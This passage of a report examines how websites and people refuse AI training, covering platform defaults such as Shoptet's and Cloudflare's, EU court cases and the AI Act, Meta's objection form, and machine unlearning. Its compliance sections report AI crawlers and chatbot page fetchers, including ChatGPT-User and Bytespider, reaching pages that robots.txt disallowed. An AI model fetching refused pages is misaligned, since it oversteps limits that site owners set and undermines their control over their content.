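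The classification seems reliable for the refusals it found. Lawenda compared it with separate labels for 300 sites, and the two differed on only one. However, a language model produced the separate labels, and a further check showed only that the software had caught at least 76% of all refusals.

### Defaults and switches

Refusals are common where a platform sets them by default and rare where owners have to switch them on.

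| Setting | If the owner does nothing | Share of sites that refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IdoSell, Polish shops | The site refuses | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Hungarian shops | The site refuses | 67.0% |
| Shoptet, Slovak shops | The site refuses | 62.4% |
| Shoptet, Czech shops | The site refuses | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | The site doesn't refuse | 0.32–2.09% |
| Squarespace's AI setting | The site doesn't refuse | 0.19% |

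IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant allows them. Shoptet, which serves mainly Czech and Slovak shops, has separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training. By default, it allows search, sets no preference for AI answers and disallows training. Lawenda confirmed these defaults by opening a trial shop.

About 1% of Shoptet's shops expressly permit all three uses. The rest, at least a third, have no line on the subject, and it isn't clear why. Judging by archived copies of 25 shops' files, Shoptet introduced the default between mid-August and mid-September 2026. It is unlikely that so many merchants had changed a new setting by October, so the default probably never reached some shops.

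These defaults favour the person whose data is at stake, whereas most chatbots train on users' conversations unless they object. People tend to keep both kinds of default, so the large difference in objection rates between the two groups may be weak evidence of how they feel.

Liu and colleagues found that 17% of artists' Squarespace sites refused AI crawlers, about ninety times the rate among the Squarespace sites in Lawenda's five countries. The two groups differ in language and date as well as occupation, but the gap suggests that owners with a strong reason to refuse use the switch far more often. Some other owners may not know about the switch, and some probably don't care.

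### The Czech shops

On Lawenda's list, 3.82% of Czech sites refuse AI training. About 78% of those sites carry Shoptet's line, and without them the Czech rate would be 0.84%. The same calculation reduces the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. Without their own largest sources of refusals, Germany and Poland would have rates of 0.58% and 1.68%, so the Czech and Slovak rates would no longer stand out.

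The calculation assumes that none of Shoptet's merchants would have refused on their own, but relaxing that assumption makes little difference. Roughly 490 in every 10,000 Czech sites are Shoptet shops. The highest rate of use that Lawenda found for any such setting was 2.1%. If that share of Shoptet's merchants had used a switch, about 10 more sites in every 10,000 would refuse, and the Czech rate would be 0.94%.

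In Lawenda's statistical models, too, platforms account for most of the gap between Czech and German opt-out rates. The Czech rate is 3.24 percentage points higher, but the difference shrinks to 0.33 points after accounting for which platform each site uses. More Czech site owners use a platform that refuses AI training for them, and they don't appear to be much more hostile to it than German owners.

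The timing also affects how to interpret consent decay. Shoptet's default was only weeks old in October, so the Czech rate was probably below 1% in July. Anyone who measured it in both months would have seen refusals roughly quadruple and might have mistaken the increase for a change in public opinion.

The effect on models is harder to judge, because Lawenda counted sites and didn't measure how much text they hold. Shop pages contain many product descriptions, some of which will also appear on other shops' sites. But there is much less Czech and Slovak text online than English, so one company's decision could matter more in those languages.

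### Why Common Crawl's lists miss refusals

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that bars its crawler, CCBot, rarely enters its archive. A list of websites drawn from the archive therefore misses many of the sites that refuse crawling. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes every registered .sk domain, and reached 7,787 of them.

| Slovak random sample | On Common Crawl's list | Not on the list | All |
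| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites reached | 2,010 | 5,777 | 7,787 |
| Refuse and name CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% | 2.13% |
| Refuse without naming CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% | 2.17% |
| All refusals | 2.94% | 4.78% | 4.30% |

Of the 7,787 sites in the sample, 335 refuse AI training. At the 2.94% rate found on Common Crawl's list, the total would be only 229, about a third lower. Nearly all the difference comes from sites that name CCBot. Other refusals are no more common off the list than on it.

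Platform defaults account for 71% of refusals on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample. Shoptet's line doesn't block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list, while 46 of the 47 sampled sites with Cloudflare's managed robots.txt had dropped off it. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but nobody can say by how much because the Czech registry doesn't publish its domains.

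Even the better Slovak estimate leaves platforms with a large role. Companies wrote the text of 44% of the refusals in the sample, though this includes 47 sites whose owners made the decision themselves by switching on a ready-made refusal.

The study has other limits. It describes a single month, and Lawenda formed the hypotheses after a first look at the data, so they need testing on new data. The Polish list drew on more sources than the others, which raised its rate. The study counted shops that had replaced their platform's file as having no platform, so the models probably overstate the platforms' effect. The files Lawenda collected don't show network blocks, so they miss much of what companies such as Cloudflare do, which probably makes the models understate that effect. Lawenda also didn't ask any site owners whether they knew about the setting or agreed with it.

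### How Cloudflare's defaults changed

Cloudflare can refuse crawlers for its customers through robots.txt or a network block. In July 2024, it introduced its first one-click block on AI crawlers, which customers had to turn on.

On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began asking the owners of new domains whether to allow AI crawlers. It described this both as a choice for owners and as a "new default setting". On the same day, it launched a marketplace in which sites could charge crawlers for access. By December, its customers had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. That figure measures crawler traffic and doesn't show how many owners refused access, since one crawler can make millions of requests.

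In September 2025 the company introduced Content Signals, short statements in robots.txt that let an owner answer yes or no to three uses of a page: building a search index ("search"), supplying material to a model while it answers ("ai-input"), and training ("ai-train"). Leaving one out neither grants nor refuses permission.

Most sites that had Content Signals at launch had not written the signals themselves. Cloudflare (2025) reported that more than 3.8 million domains already used its managed robots.txt to refuse training, and CircleID's *Cloudflare challenges Google's AI dominance with new web content policy* reported that the signals would apply automatically to millions of domains. For these customers, the new line at least repeated their earlier choice to refuse training.

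In July 2026, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced a fourth signal for how much of a page a company may reuse. Its three levels allow a crawler to keep nothing, to index and quote with a link, or to summarise and reproduce in full. Cloudflare set the middle level for every customer with a managed robots.txt, although those customers had never said how much reuse they would allow.

#### The plan to block Googlebot

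The same announcement, dated 1 July 2026, divided AI crawlers by purpose into search crawlers, training crawlers, and agents, which fetch pages for a user. From 15 September, new domains would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements but still allow search crawlers.

The most disruptive change concerned crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI training, as Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's do. Cloudflare planned to apply the strictest relevant rule to them, so sites that blocked training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot. This would have included existing customers who had used the older one-click block. If a site's owner had clicked it in 2024 and forgotten about it, the site could have disappeared from Google's search results unless the owner changed the setting in time.

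Cloudflare softened the plan on 21 August. In a post introducing a tool called Bot Preference Sync, Lee, in *Say it once*, described a new option that refuses training in robots.txt while still admitting some of these dual-purpose crawlers for search. To qualify, a company has to meet four conditions:

- It respects a refusal of training in robots.txt.
- It lets site owners opt out of AI summaries.
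- It shows owners which pages were available for training and how their pages performed in search.
- It can show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare also narrowed its defaults, so new customers now start with training refused only if they say they earn money from advertising. Everyone else starts with no restrictions. Bot Preference Sync, which writes the customer's settings into robots.txt and adds new crawlers to the list over time, is on by default for all new customers.

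Cloudflare dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training on 15 September, the day the plan was due to take effect. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, explains that customers who refuse training can now stay in search at Google, Apple and Microsoft. Cloudflare still blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Owners can also choose to block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot completely.

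### What Google, Apple and Microsoft have committed to

Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) calls the September arrangement a "shared model" with the three companies and labels their crawlers "Accountable". The companies' commitments were at different stages.

| Company | How a site can refuse training now | What is still to come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Name Google-Extended in robots.txt | Support in 2027 for the refusal shared by several developers |
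| Apple | Name Applebot-Extended in robots.txt | Apple was not among the four companies that announced the shared refusal |
| Microsoft | Add a tag to each page | Support for the shared refusal in robots.txt from 1 February 2027 |

Southern (2026) confirms in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honour refusals of training, while Microsoft's support for robots.txt was still pending. Cloudflare therefore gave Microsoft the label before Microsoft had met the first of the August conditions in practice. Until February, Microsoft will not act on a refusal from a customer who relies on Cloudflare's setting alone. Layershift's *Which AI Bots Should You Allow on Your Website?* explains that Microsoft's "noarchive" tag keeps a page out of training, but also out of answers from its Copilot assistant.

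Google's part is less new than it looks, because site owners have been able to refuse training for Gemini through Google-Extended and stay in Google Search since 2023. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, complained in December 2025 that publishers couldn't refuse AI without also leaving search. His complaint was stronger for AI summaries in search results, which Cloudflare's second condition covers. Site owners would mainly gain an opt-out from those summaries, better reporting and Microsoft's support for robots.txt, if the companies deliver them.

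Cloudflare has to let all three crawlers access the page because search depends on it. Cloudflare cannot control whether a crawler's operator then trains on the page.

Platforms also have to decide whether to include the shared opt-out signal that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that no existing robots.txt rule counts as the new signal, so neither Shoptet's line nor a general ban on all crawlers qualifies. According to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, the proposal treats the absence of a signal as permission to train, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will keep their existing controls. Few owners are likely to add the signal by hand, so its spread will depend mostly on which platforms include it by default.

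### Why 17% and 1% can both be right

Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare sites refuse AI training and under 1% refuse search. Lawenda found Cloudflare's managed robots.txt on at most 2.09% of Cloudflare sites, and a refusal of any kind on 1.3% of all sites.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each figure counts. Rijo's figure includes sites that block training crawlers on the network, whereas Lawenda could see only what sites published. Cloudflare's customers also aren't typical site owners. The company has offered them a simple switch since 2024 and has asked new ones about AI crawlers since 2025, whereas most site owners have never had to decide. Sites that block CCBot also tend to drop out of Common Crawl's archive, and therefore out of Lawenda's five lists.

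If Cloudflare serves a fifth of all domains and 17% of those refuse training, its customers' refusals cover about 3.4% of all domains. That would exceed the total rate Lawenda found on every list except the Czech one. The calculation assumes that sites and domains are roughly equivalent and that Cloudflare's customers are spread evenly, but it suggests studies of robots.txt may miss one of the most common ways to refuse.

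Cloudflare is turning its customers' existing blocks into rules in robots.txt. Lawenda's October crawl should have detected these rules, yet only 4.3% of the Slovak random sample refused by any visible method. Cloudflare may have converted few sites by then, since Lee says the company will first ask customers with the older managed file to confirm their preferences. Cloudflare's Slovak customers may also refuse less often than its other customers.

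The 17% doesn't measure owners' wishes any better than Lawenda's figures do. It presumably combines owners who clicked a button, owners who answered a prompt, and owners of advertising-funded sites who kept a default. Defaults also partly explain why so few refuse search, because Cloudflare allows it unless the customer blocks it.

### Whose influence a default represents

Platforms have a good case that they put their customers' scattered wishes into effect. In July 2025, Cloudflare found that only 37% of its 10,000 most popular domains had a robots.txt file. Nearly all the artists that Liu and colleagues surveyed wanted to keep AI crawlers out, but most had never heard of the file. A platform can keep a current list of crawlers and block those that ignore robots.txt. If most of its customers dislike AI training, refusing by default does what they would have done themselves with more time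 and knowledge.

A large platform can also bargain. If one shop blocks Googlebot, it loses its visitors from search, with little effect on Google. Cloudflare threatened to block Googlebot across a large part of the web, and within eleven weeks it announced an arrangement with three of the world's largest technology companies. The threat may not have caused the agreement, and Cloudflare made a concession by dropping the planned block. Still, no individual site owner could have started that negotiation.

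The case against letting platforms set the opt-out is that they may be pursuing their own aims. Cloudflare's July plan would have risked customers' search traffic, even for those who had only asked to block AI bots. The company also has a commercial interest in making crawlers ask permission, because a market for access is worth more to the company that runs it when more sites are closed to crawlers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that Cloudflare paired the plan with a scheme to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer.

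Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* (2025) warned that the company was becoming a "central arbiter" of information online and called for open, community-driven tools instead. The criticism is weakened by the fact that Cloudflare's customers can change their settings, but the available settings also shape what they can ask for. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, notes that Bot Preference Sync works from three settings and cannot treat individual crawlers differently. A publisher that has licensed its articles only to OpenAI has to turn the tool off and write its own robots.txt.

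Platforms can also misjudge what their customers want. Lee gives the example of a furniture shop that may want AI companies to train on everything it publishes, so that a chatbot recommends its sofas. Shoptet and IdoSell serve this kind of business, and both refuse training by default. Most of their merchants may agree with that, but if they don't, the platforms are reducing their customers' visibility without asking them.

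In Lawenda's figures, at most 2.1% of owners refuse when they have to use a switch, compared with 60% to 95% when the platform refuses for them. If owners on both kinds of platform want the same things, the platform's choice determines the outcome for roughly 58% to 93% of them. The platforms have different customers, so the true range may be wider, but only a very large difference in attitudes could explain the gap.

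Lawenda calls these signals delegated consent, because a platform sets them on its users' behalf. The term also fits sites that remain open because their platform never writes a refusal, since their owners haven't made a decision either. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss Shoptet's refusals as inauthentic while treating the lack of a refusal on a Wix site as agreement.

Who sets the opt-out may not matter for keeping data out of training, since a merchant who dislikes AI training benefits as much from Shoptet's default as from a personal decision. But it greatly affects bargaining power. A developer that wants the text of thousands of Czech shops doesn't have to persuade their owners, because Shoptet could allow access to most of them by changing one setting. The platform therefore mainly holds the power to withhold the data and to demand something for it, and merchants share in that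 power only if the platform consults them or passes on what it gains.

Owners' answers to a neutral question would be the best evidence of what they want. Cloudflare has asked new customers such a question since July 2025, so it should know what share chose to block AI crawlers. Shoptet could ask a random group of new merchants to make the same choice, with no answer preselected. If nearly all of them chose to block AI crawlers, the default would just save merchants a step, but if only a tenth did, it would reflect the wishes of a small minority.

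### Whether a default counts in law

Under EU copyright law, a reservation has to come from the rightholder. It is an open question whether a refusal meets this requirement if a platform wrote it and the rightholder may never have seen it. On Lawenda's lists, the answer would determine the status of 15% to 78% of refusals, depending on the country.

In the closest case so far, the photographer Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg treated an image agency's reservation of rights as the photographer's own, because the agency held a licence and acted under a contract. A platform could argue that its customers have likewise let it write their robots.txt. But the comparison is imperfect because an image agency deals in the rights to its photographers' pictures, while a shop platform usually does not.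 The merchant may not hold the rights either, if the manufacturer supplied the product photographs.

A practical argument for accepting defaults is that an ordinary robots.txt file does not show whether the owner chose the refusal, and a developer can hardly ask millions of merchants. If courts rejected defaults, developers could use Lawenda's method to recognise a platform's template and ignore every refusal that matched it, including those of merchants who had seen the setting and deliberately left it on.

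Courts may also reject refusals that owners write themselves. In 2024, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. In Lawenda's study, 20% to 42% of the sites that refuse by naming crawlers name only one company's. A Budapest appeal court, however, accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine. The European Commission has consulted on which technical forms should count but had not published a list by October 2026. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the Kneschke case for 3 September but had not ruled by October either.

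Lawenda suggests that platforms could keep opting sites out by default but tell the owners, ask every owner during sign-up, or leave owners to change a setting themselves. The default opts out the most sites, while hardly any are opted out when it is left to a setting. Asking at sign-up would probably produce fewer opt-outs than the default, but it would record each owner's decision, which is the evidence a court is most likely to look for.

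## Whether objections are honoured, and what they cannot reach

Most large AI developers' training crawlers stay off a site when researchers disallow them in its robots.txt file. Assistants that fetch pages at a user's request comply less reliably, and several of their operators say that robots.txt need not apply to them. Even a company that fully honours an objection keeps the models it has already trained, and may still get the same material from other people.

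### Training crawlers

Researchers can test compliance by setting up a website that disallows crawlers in robots.txt, then checking the server's log to see which ones still fetch the pages. Liu and colleagues did this alongside their survey of artists. Crawlers from Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Common Crawl and Meta complied, as did OpenAI's training and search crawlers. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway.

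A larger experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) gave a less reassuring result. They tried three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on their university's websites and tracked how bots of every kind responded. According to Mehri and colleagues' summary, bots complied less as the instructions became stricter. Bots that gather data for search marketing complied most, search engines' crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI crawlers and assistants were in between. Anyone who objects to AI training needs an outright ban, which bots were more likely to ignore than a milder instruction.

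The two results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues mostly saw crawlers from well-known companies, while the university's sites attracted many obscure ones. Some apparent breaches by bots that otherwise complied with objections also came from impostors using their names. Neither test provides much evidence about crawlers that don't identify themselves.

Website owners can't tell from their server logs whether Google or Apple honours a refusal to allow training, because the companies' search crawlers fetch the page either way.

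Whether a company honours an account setting is even harder to check. A ChatGPT user who switches off training has no log showing whether the company used their chats, and can rarely tell from a model's answers whether it learned from them. Only an insider, an auditor or a regulator could confirm that the company had excluded those chats.

### Pages fetched for a user

Most reported breaches of robots.txt involve pages that a chatbot loads while answering a user's question. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data showing that such visits grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

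The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells licences to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. PPC Land (2026) cites a different TollBit figure for the first half of 2026, that about 15% of the page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites had reached pages that those sites refused them.

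These three numbers don't form a trend, because the first two are shares of requests from all AI bots, including training crawlers, whereas the third is a share of page fetchers in one region. Suppose ten bots make 1,000 requests to a site, and 130 of those, all from one bot, are for pages the site has disallowed. Then 13% of the requests break the rules, but only 10% of the bots do. The rise between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show that training crawlers became less compliant either, because user requests were growing so fast that they alone could have raised the overall rate.

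The breaches in the 2026 report were concentrated in a few bots. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT, reached refused pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt, as did Bytespider and Youbot. More sites refuse ChatGPT-User than any other page fetcher, so there are more opportunities for breaches. Only 9% of European sites refuse Anthropic's equivalent, Claude-User, compared with 26% of North American sites. A bot may therefore have few breaches only because few sites refuse it.

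TollBit counts every request for a page that robots.txt disallows as a breach, even if the bot's operator never promised to obey the file. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its earlier commitment that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. OpenAI now says in its documentation that the file may not apply to this bot because a person starts each visit. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google wrote in March 2026 that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect it.

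OpenAI's argument has some force, because a person who reads one page through an assistant is doing something close to ordinary browsing, and the visit doesn't by itself put the page into a training set. For a site owner who objects only to training, the headline figures make these breaches look much more serious than they are. The breaches matter more to an owner who wanted to keep the page out of AI products altogether.

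AI assistants behaved inconsistently in small tests. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* gave 12 assistants a link to a page that robots.txt told them not to fetch. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity left it alone, and the other nine fetched it. ChatGPT obeyed even though OpenAI says the rule may not apply, but TollBit often saw it disobey. Meta's assistant was among the nine, but it had obeyed when Liu and colleagues tested it. Search Engine World tried each assistant once on one website, so its result can't show how often any of them complies. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 crawlers from outside developers, and 20 of them never checked robots.txt.

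Refusing these visits may not keep a site out of a chatbot's answers. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites and asked 18 chatbots about them. Once the content had been indexed, refusing crawlers in robots.txt or taking the site offline made little difference. The chatbots could draw on copies that their operators or outside search engines had stored, and several often seemed to repeat material that only search engines' crawlers had received. An owner who refuses AI crawlers but wants visitors from search may therefore still supply chatbots with text.

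Companies keep stored copies for different lengths of time. In TollBit's 2025 tests, Gemini kept a page for 15 minutes and ChatGPT for 30, while Claude still had its copy when testing ended after 16 days. Cloudflare's network blocks don't delete existing copies.

### What Meta's objection form covers

Meta's European form shows how much an objection can fail to cover even if the company follows it exactly. Suppose a woman has posted publicly on Instagram since 2012. She objects in September 2025, about three months after Meta began training on Europeans' posts, and Meta confirms her objection the same day. Under the rules that the Hamburg data protection authority described, her objection would have the following effects.

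| Material | Does her objection cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Her public posts and comments, in training after September 2025 | Yes, including the old ones |
| The same posts, in a model Meta trained that summer | No |
| Posts on her second account, which isn't linked to the first | No, she has to object again |
| A friend's public photograph of her | No, only the friend's objection would |
| A newspaper article that quotes one of her posts | No, it depends on the newspaper |
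| Her conversations with Meta's chatbot | No, judging by the options in May 2025 |

Photographs posted by friends are probably the largest gap for people with active social lives. If 40 friends have each posted ten public pictures of a woman, Meta has 400 pictures that she can't withdraw. If 7% of those friends object, the rate among the British chatbot users in the earlier survey, Meta can still train on about 372 of the pictures. She could ask each friend to object or delete the pictures, but that would take far longer than filling in her own form.

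If she had objected before 27 May 2025, none of her own posts would have been used in this training. Objecting was therefore most useful for old posts in the few weeks between Meta's announcement and the start of training.

Meta's form does work as a rule about which accounts Meta may draw on from now on, but that is narrower than many people would expect from an objection to the use of their personal data. Campaigners such as noyb have challenged the training itself, partly because the form leaves so much uncovered.

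### Copies and archives

Website owners' objections can also come too late. A new line in robots.txt applies from a crawler's next visit, but Common Crawl has been archiving pages since 2008, so a developer can train on an old copy without crawling the site. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it forbids only direct scraping.

Asking Common Crawl to delete its copies may not help. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, although its archive files appeared unchanged since 2016. Its director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that the file format didn't allow deletion. Common Crawl has defended its handling of removal requests. Even if it deleted everything publishers asked it to, developers who had already downloaded the archive would still have their copies.

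Old copies matter less for news, because a newspaper that closed its site to crawlers in 2023 has kept its later reporting out of the archive. A novelist whose books came out in 2010 gains much less from refusing now.

### Data that a company has to keep

In most cases, an objection to training limits what a company may do with a person's data but does not make the company delete it. A court can also require the company to keep data that the user has tried to delete.

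In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have erased, including conversations that users had deleted. The order, made in the New York Times's copyright case against the company, covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

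The order didn't permit OpenAI to train on the logs. OpenAI said it stored them separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team. A user who had opted out of training and deleted a chat therefore kept some protection, but the chat still existed, and lawyers in a dispute between two companies might ask to see it.

### Why a trained model can't easily forget

Training adjusts the same billions of numbers in response to every passage, so one person's influence mixes with everyone else's and an engineer can't delete it separately. The only sure way to remove it is to train the model again without that person's data, which costs about as much as the first time. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion would require retraining only one. With 100 parts, a single request would require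 redoing 1% of the training, but 100 requests scattered at random would affect about 63 parts. A large language model trained on a hundredth of the data would also be much worse than one trained on all of it.

Researchers have therefore looked for methods that take less computing power, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. In 2024, Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight of them by trying to remove news articles and the Harry Potter books from what models had learned. Most methods reduced the models' ability to reproduce the text or answer questions about it, but all but one left strong signs that the text had been in the training data. The methods also often made the models worse in general, and they worked poorly when requests came one after another, as objections do. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and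 colleagues found that models that seemed to have lost most of the target material recovered much of it when engineers compressed them to run on less computing power.

These methods may be able to stop a model from reciting a particular book, but they don't yet give people a dependable way to remove their data from a trained model. None of the objection mechanisms described above does either. A company can filter a person's name out of a chatbot's answers, but the filter doesn't change the model.

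The problem shrinks if developers replace their models often. A new model trained from scratch without the objector's data learns nothing directly from it, and the old model eventually goes out of use. The data can still have some influence if the developer trains the new model on text the old one generated. People outside the company usually can't tell how much of that text it used.

### What became of opt-out registers

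The best-known register came from Spawning, a start-up founded by artists and technologists. In 2022, it launched a website called Have I Been Trained? People could use it to search LAION-5B, the image collection used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and ask for their pictures to be left out of future training. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, agreed to respect those requests when it trained the third version.

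By March 2023, the list contained about 80 million images, but platforms had registered many of them in bulk, so the total doesn't show how many people objected. It was also a small share of what developers could use. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) puts the LAION collection at 5.85 billion image-text pairs, so 80 million is equivalent to about 1.4% of it.

The register worked only if developers chose to consult it. Stability AI's promise didn't bind its competitors, who could train on the same pictures. Spawning also identified images largely by their web addresses, so an entry could miss copies posted elsewhere. Spawning later worked on assembling copyright-free images, which developers can use without checking a list of refusals.

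OpenAI could have guaranteed that its own engineers used a list of objections, but it didn't deliver its overdue Media Manager. Spawning had a working list, but too few developers committed to using it. The certified registries that Keller and Posth propose could have the same problem if they lack legal force.

### The LAION case

The legal force of a refusal depends heavily on the jurisdiction. *Putting GenAI on Notice* concludes that ignoring robots.txt is not clearly illegal in the United States. In the EU, commercial developers have to respect a valid reservation of rights, and the main dispute is over what makes one valid.

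The photographer Kneschke's case against LAION depended on this question. In 2021, LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's pictures from an image agency's website to check whether the picture matched its description. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading, but they were written in ordinary English, and German law requires a reservation of rights to be machine-readable.

In 2024, Hamburg's Regional Court ruled for LAION against a photographer because LAION was carrying out scientific research, which a reservation can't prevent. The judges remarked in passing that a reservation written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. The Higher Regional Court dismissed the photographer's appeal on 10 December 2025. It accepted that the agency's reservation could count as the photographer's own, but was not persuaded that software in 2021 could have read and acted on the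 terms. According to Lawenda, the court said that it is disputed whether ordinary language qualifies, and that the law doesn't require a particular technology. It listed robots.txt and the TDMRep protocol among the forms under discussion.

If the test depends on what software could do at the time of copying, the same sentence might be invalid for a copy made in 2021 and valid for one made today. AI developers would find it hard to argue in 2026 that no software can understand a sentence forbidding AI training. But a crawler that visits millions of sites would need to find the right page on each one and interpret it correctly, which is slower and less certain than reading a standard line in robots.txt.

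Lawenda's crawl suggests that the answer would make little difference to most small websites. Between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites, depending on the country, refused data mining or AI training in their terms. In Germany, counting sites that refused only in their terms would add about 5% to the number of opt-outs. The effect could be much greater when measured by the amount of text, because terms of service restrict far more of C4 than robots.txt does. However, courts might not treat an old ban on scraping as a reservation against AI training.

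Publishers can reduce the risk by refusing in several ways at once. In March 2026, IPTC recommended thirteen techniques, including robots.txt, plain-language statements and firewall blocks.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the LAION case on 3 September 2026, as Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported that day. Zeitgeistish gives 17 December as the decision date. The court could clarify what counts as machine-readable, or decide the case on the research exception and leave that question open.

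### The first case at the EU's Court of Justice

The Court of Justice could settle whether the exception for text and data mining covers training at all. There are three possible answers, and each would give individual refusals a different role:

- If training doesn't copy works in the legal sense, developers need no permission, and a reservation has nothing to restrict.
- If training copies works and the exception covers it, developers may train unless the rightholder refuses. This is the opt-out that the AI Act assumes.
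- If training copies works and the exception doesn't cover it, developers generally need permission first, so copyright law would already require an opt-in.

The question reached the court through Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it not answer the two questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives two reasons. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the use that the publisher's right covers.

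The first reason shows how hard it is to enforce a refusal. A publisher can see that a chatbot is summarising its articles, but it usually can't prove which texts a model was trained on years earlier.

Szpunar nevertheless discussed training at length, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He treats training as involving copying works. He also finds that the three-step test, which confines copyright exceptions to special cases that don't unduly harm rightholders, gives no reason to read the mining exception differently. That reasoning points towards the second answer, and so towards keeping the opt-out. His opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule.

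On the other two questions, Szpunar advised that a chatbot can in some circumstances infringe press publishers' rights when it retrieves articles and reuses them in its answers. The law may therefore be stricter about fetching pages for users than about training, although some AI companies treat a user's request as a reason to ignore robots.txt.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion's economics, counting 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, though no competition authority has found that they can. If it is wrong, a publisher could hold a valid right to refuse and still be unable to afford to use it.

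### Enforcement under the AI Act

The AI Act gives reservations a second route to enforcement. Since August 2025, it has required model providers to identify and respect them. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies to any provider that sells a model in the EU, wherever it did the training. This matters because copyright law is territorial, and it is unclear how far EU copyright protects a European author against copying in an American data centre.

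The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show how they meet the duty, but Meta refused to sign it. Lawenda notes that following the code doesn't prove a company has complied with copyright law, and that the code leaves other valid forms of reservation in force. So a provider that obeyed every robots.txt file could still lose a case over a reservation made another way.

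These powers are better suited to correcting a company's general practice than to helping one author. According to the preamble, the Commission's AI Office should check whether providers meet their obligations without assessing the training data work by work. A photographer who believes a developer ignored their reservation would still have to sue and would need evidence that the developer had used their picture.

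The Act also makes developers publish a summary of their training data, but this summary will help large publishers more than small ones. The Commission's template requires most developers to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A national newspaper could probably use the list to see whether a developer had taken its articles. If a small blog is missing from the list, its owner can't tell whether the developer respected their refusal or took too little text to have to list the blog.

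## What withdrawal does to models and to their developers

When a developer honours an objection, it trains its next model without that text. In experiments with small models, doing this barely changed the models' general knowledge but reduced their medical knowledge somewhat. Developers can also buy, generate or collect other text, and most of the money they pay for text goes to companies that hold a lot of it. Refusals can still affect what a model learns, because the owners of some kinds of website refuse far more often than others.

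### Training with and without the refused websites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational English web pages from Common Crawl's archive. They then made a second version, with 8% fewer tokens, by removing the pages that were closed to AI crawlers from any of eleven organisations in January 2025. They trained a separate model on 100 billion tokens from each version. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns.

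On ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without the sites that refused averaged 42.8%. The difference is too small to matter, and it depends on one test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on everything would be ahead by 0.3 points instead.

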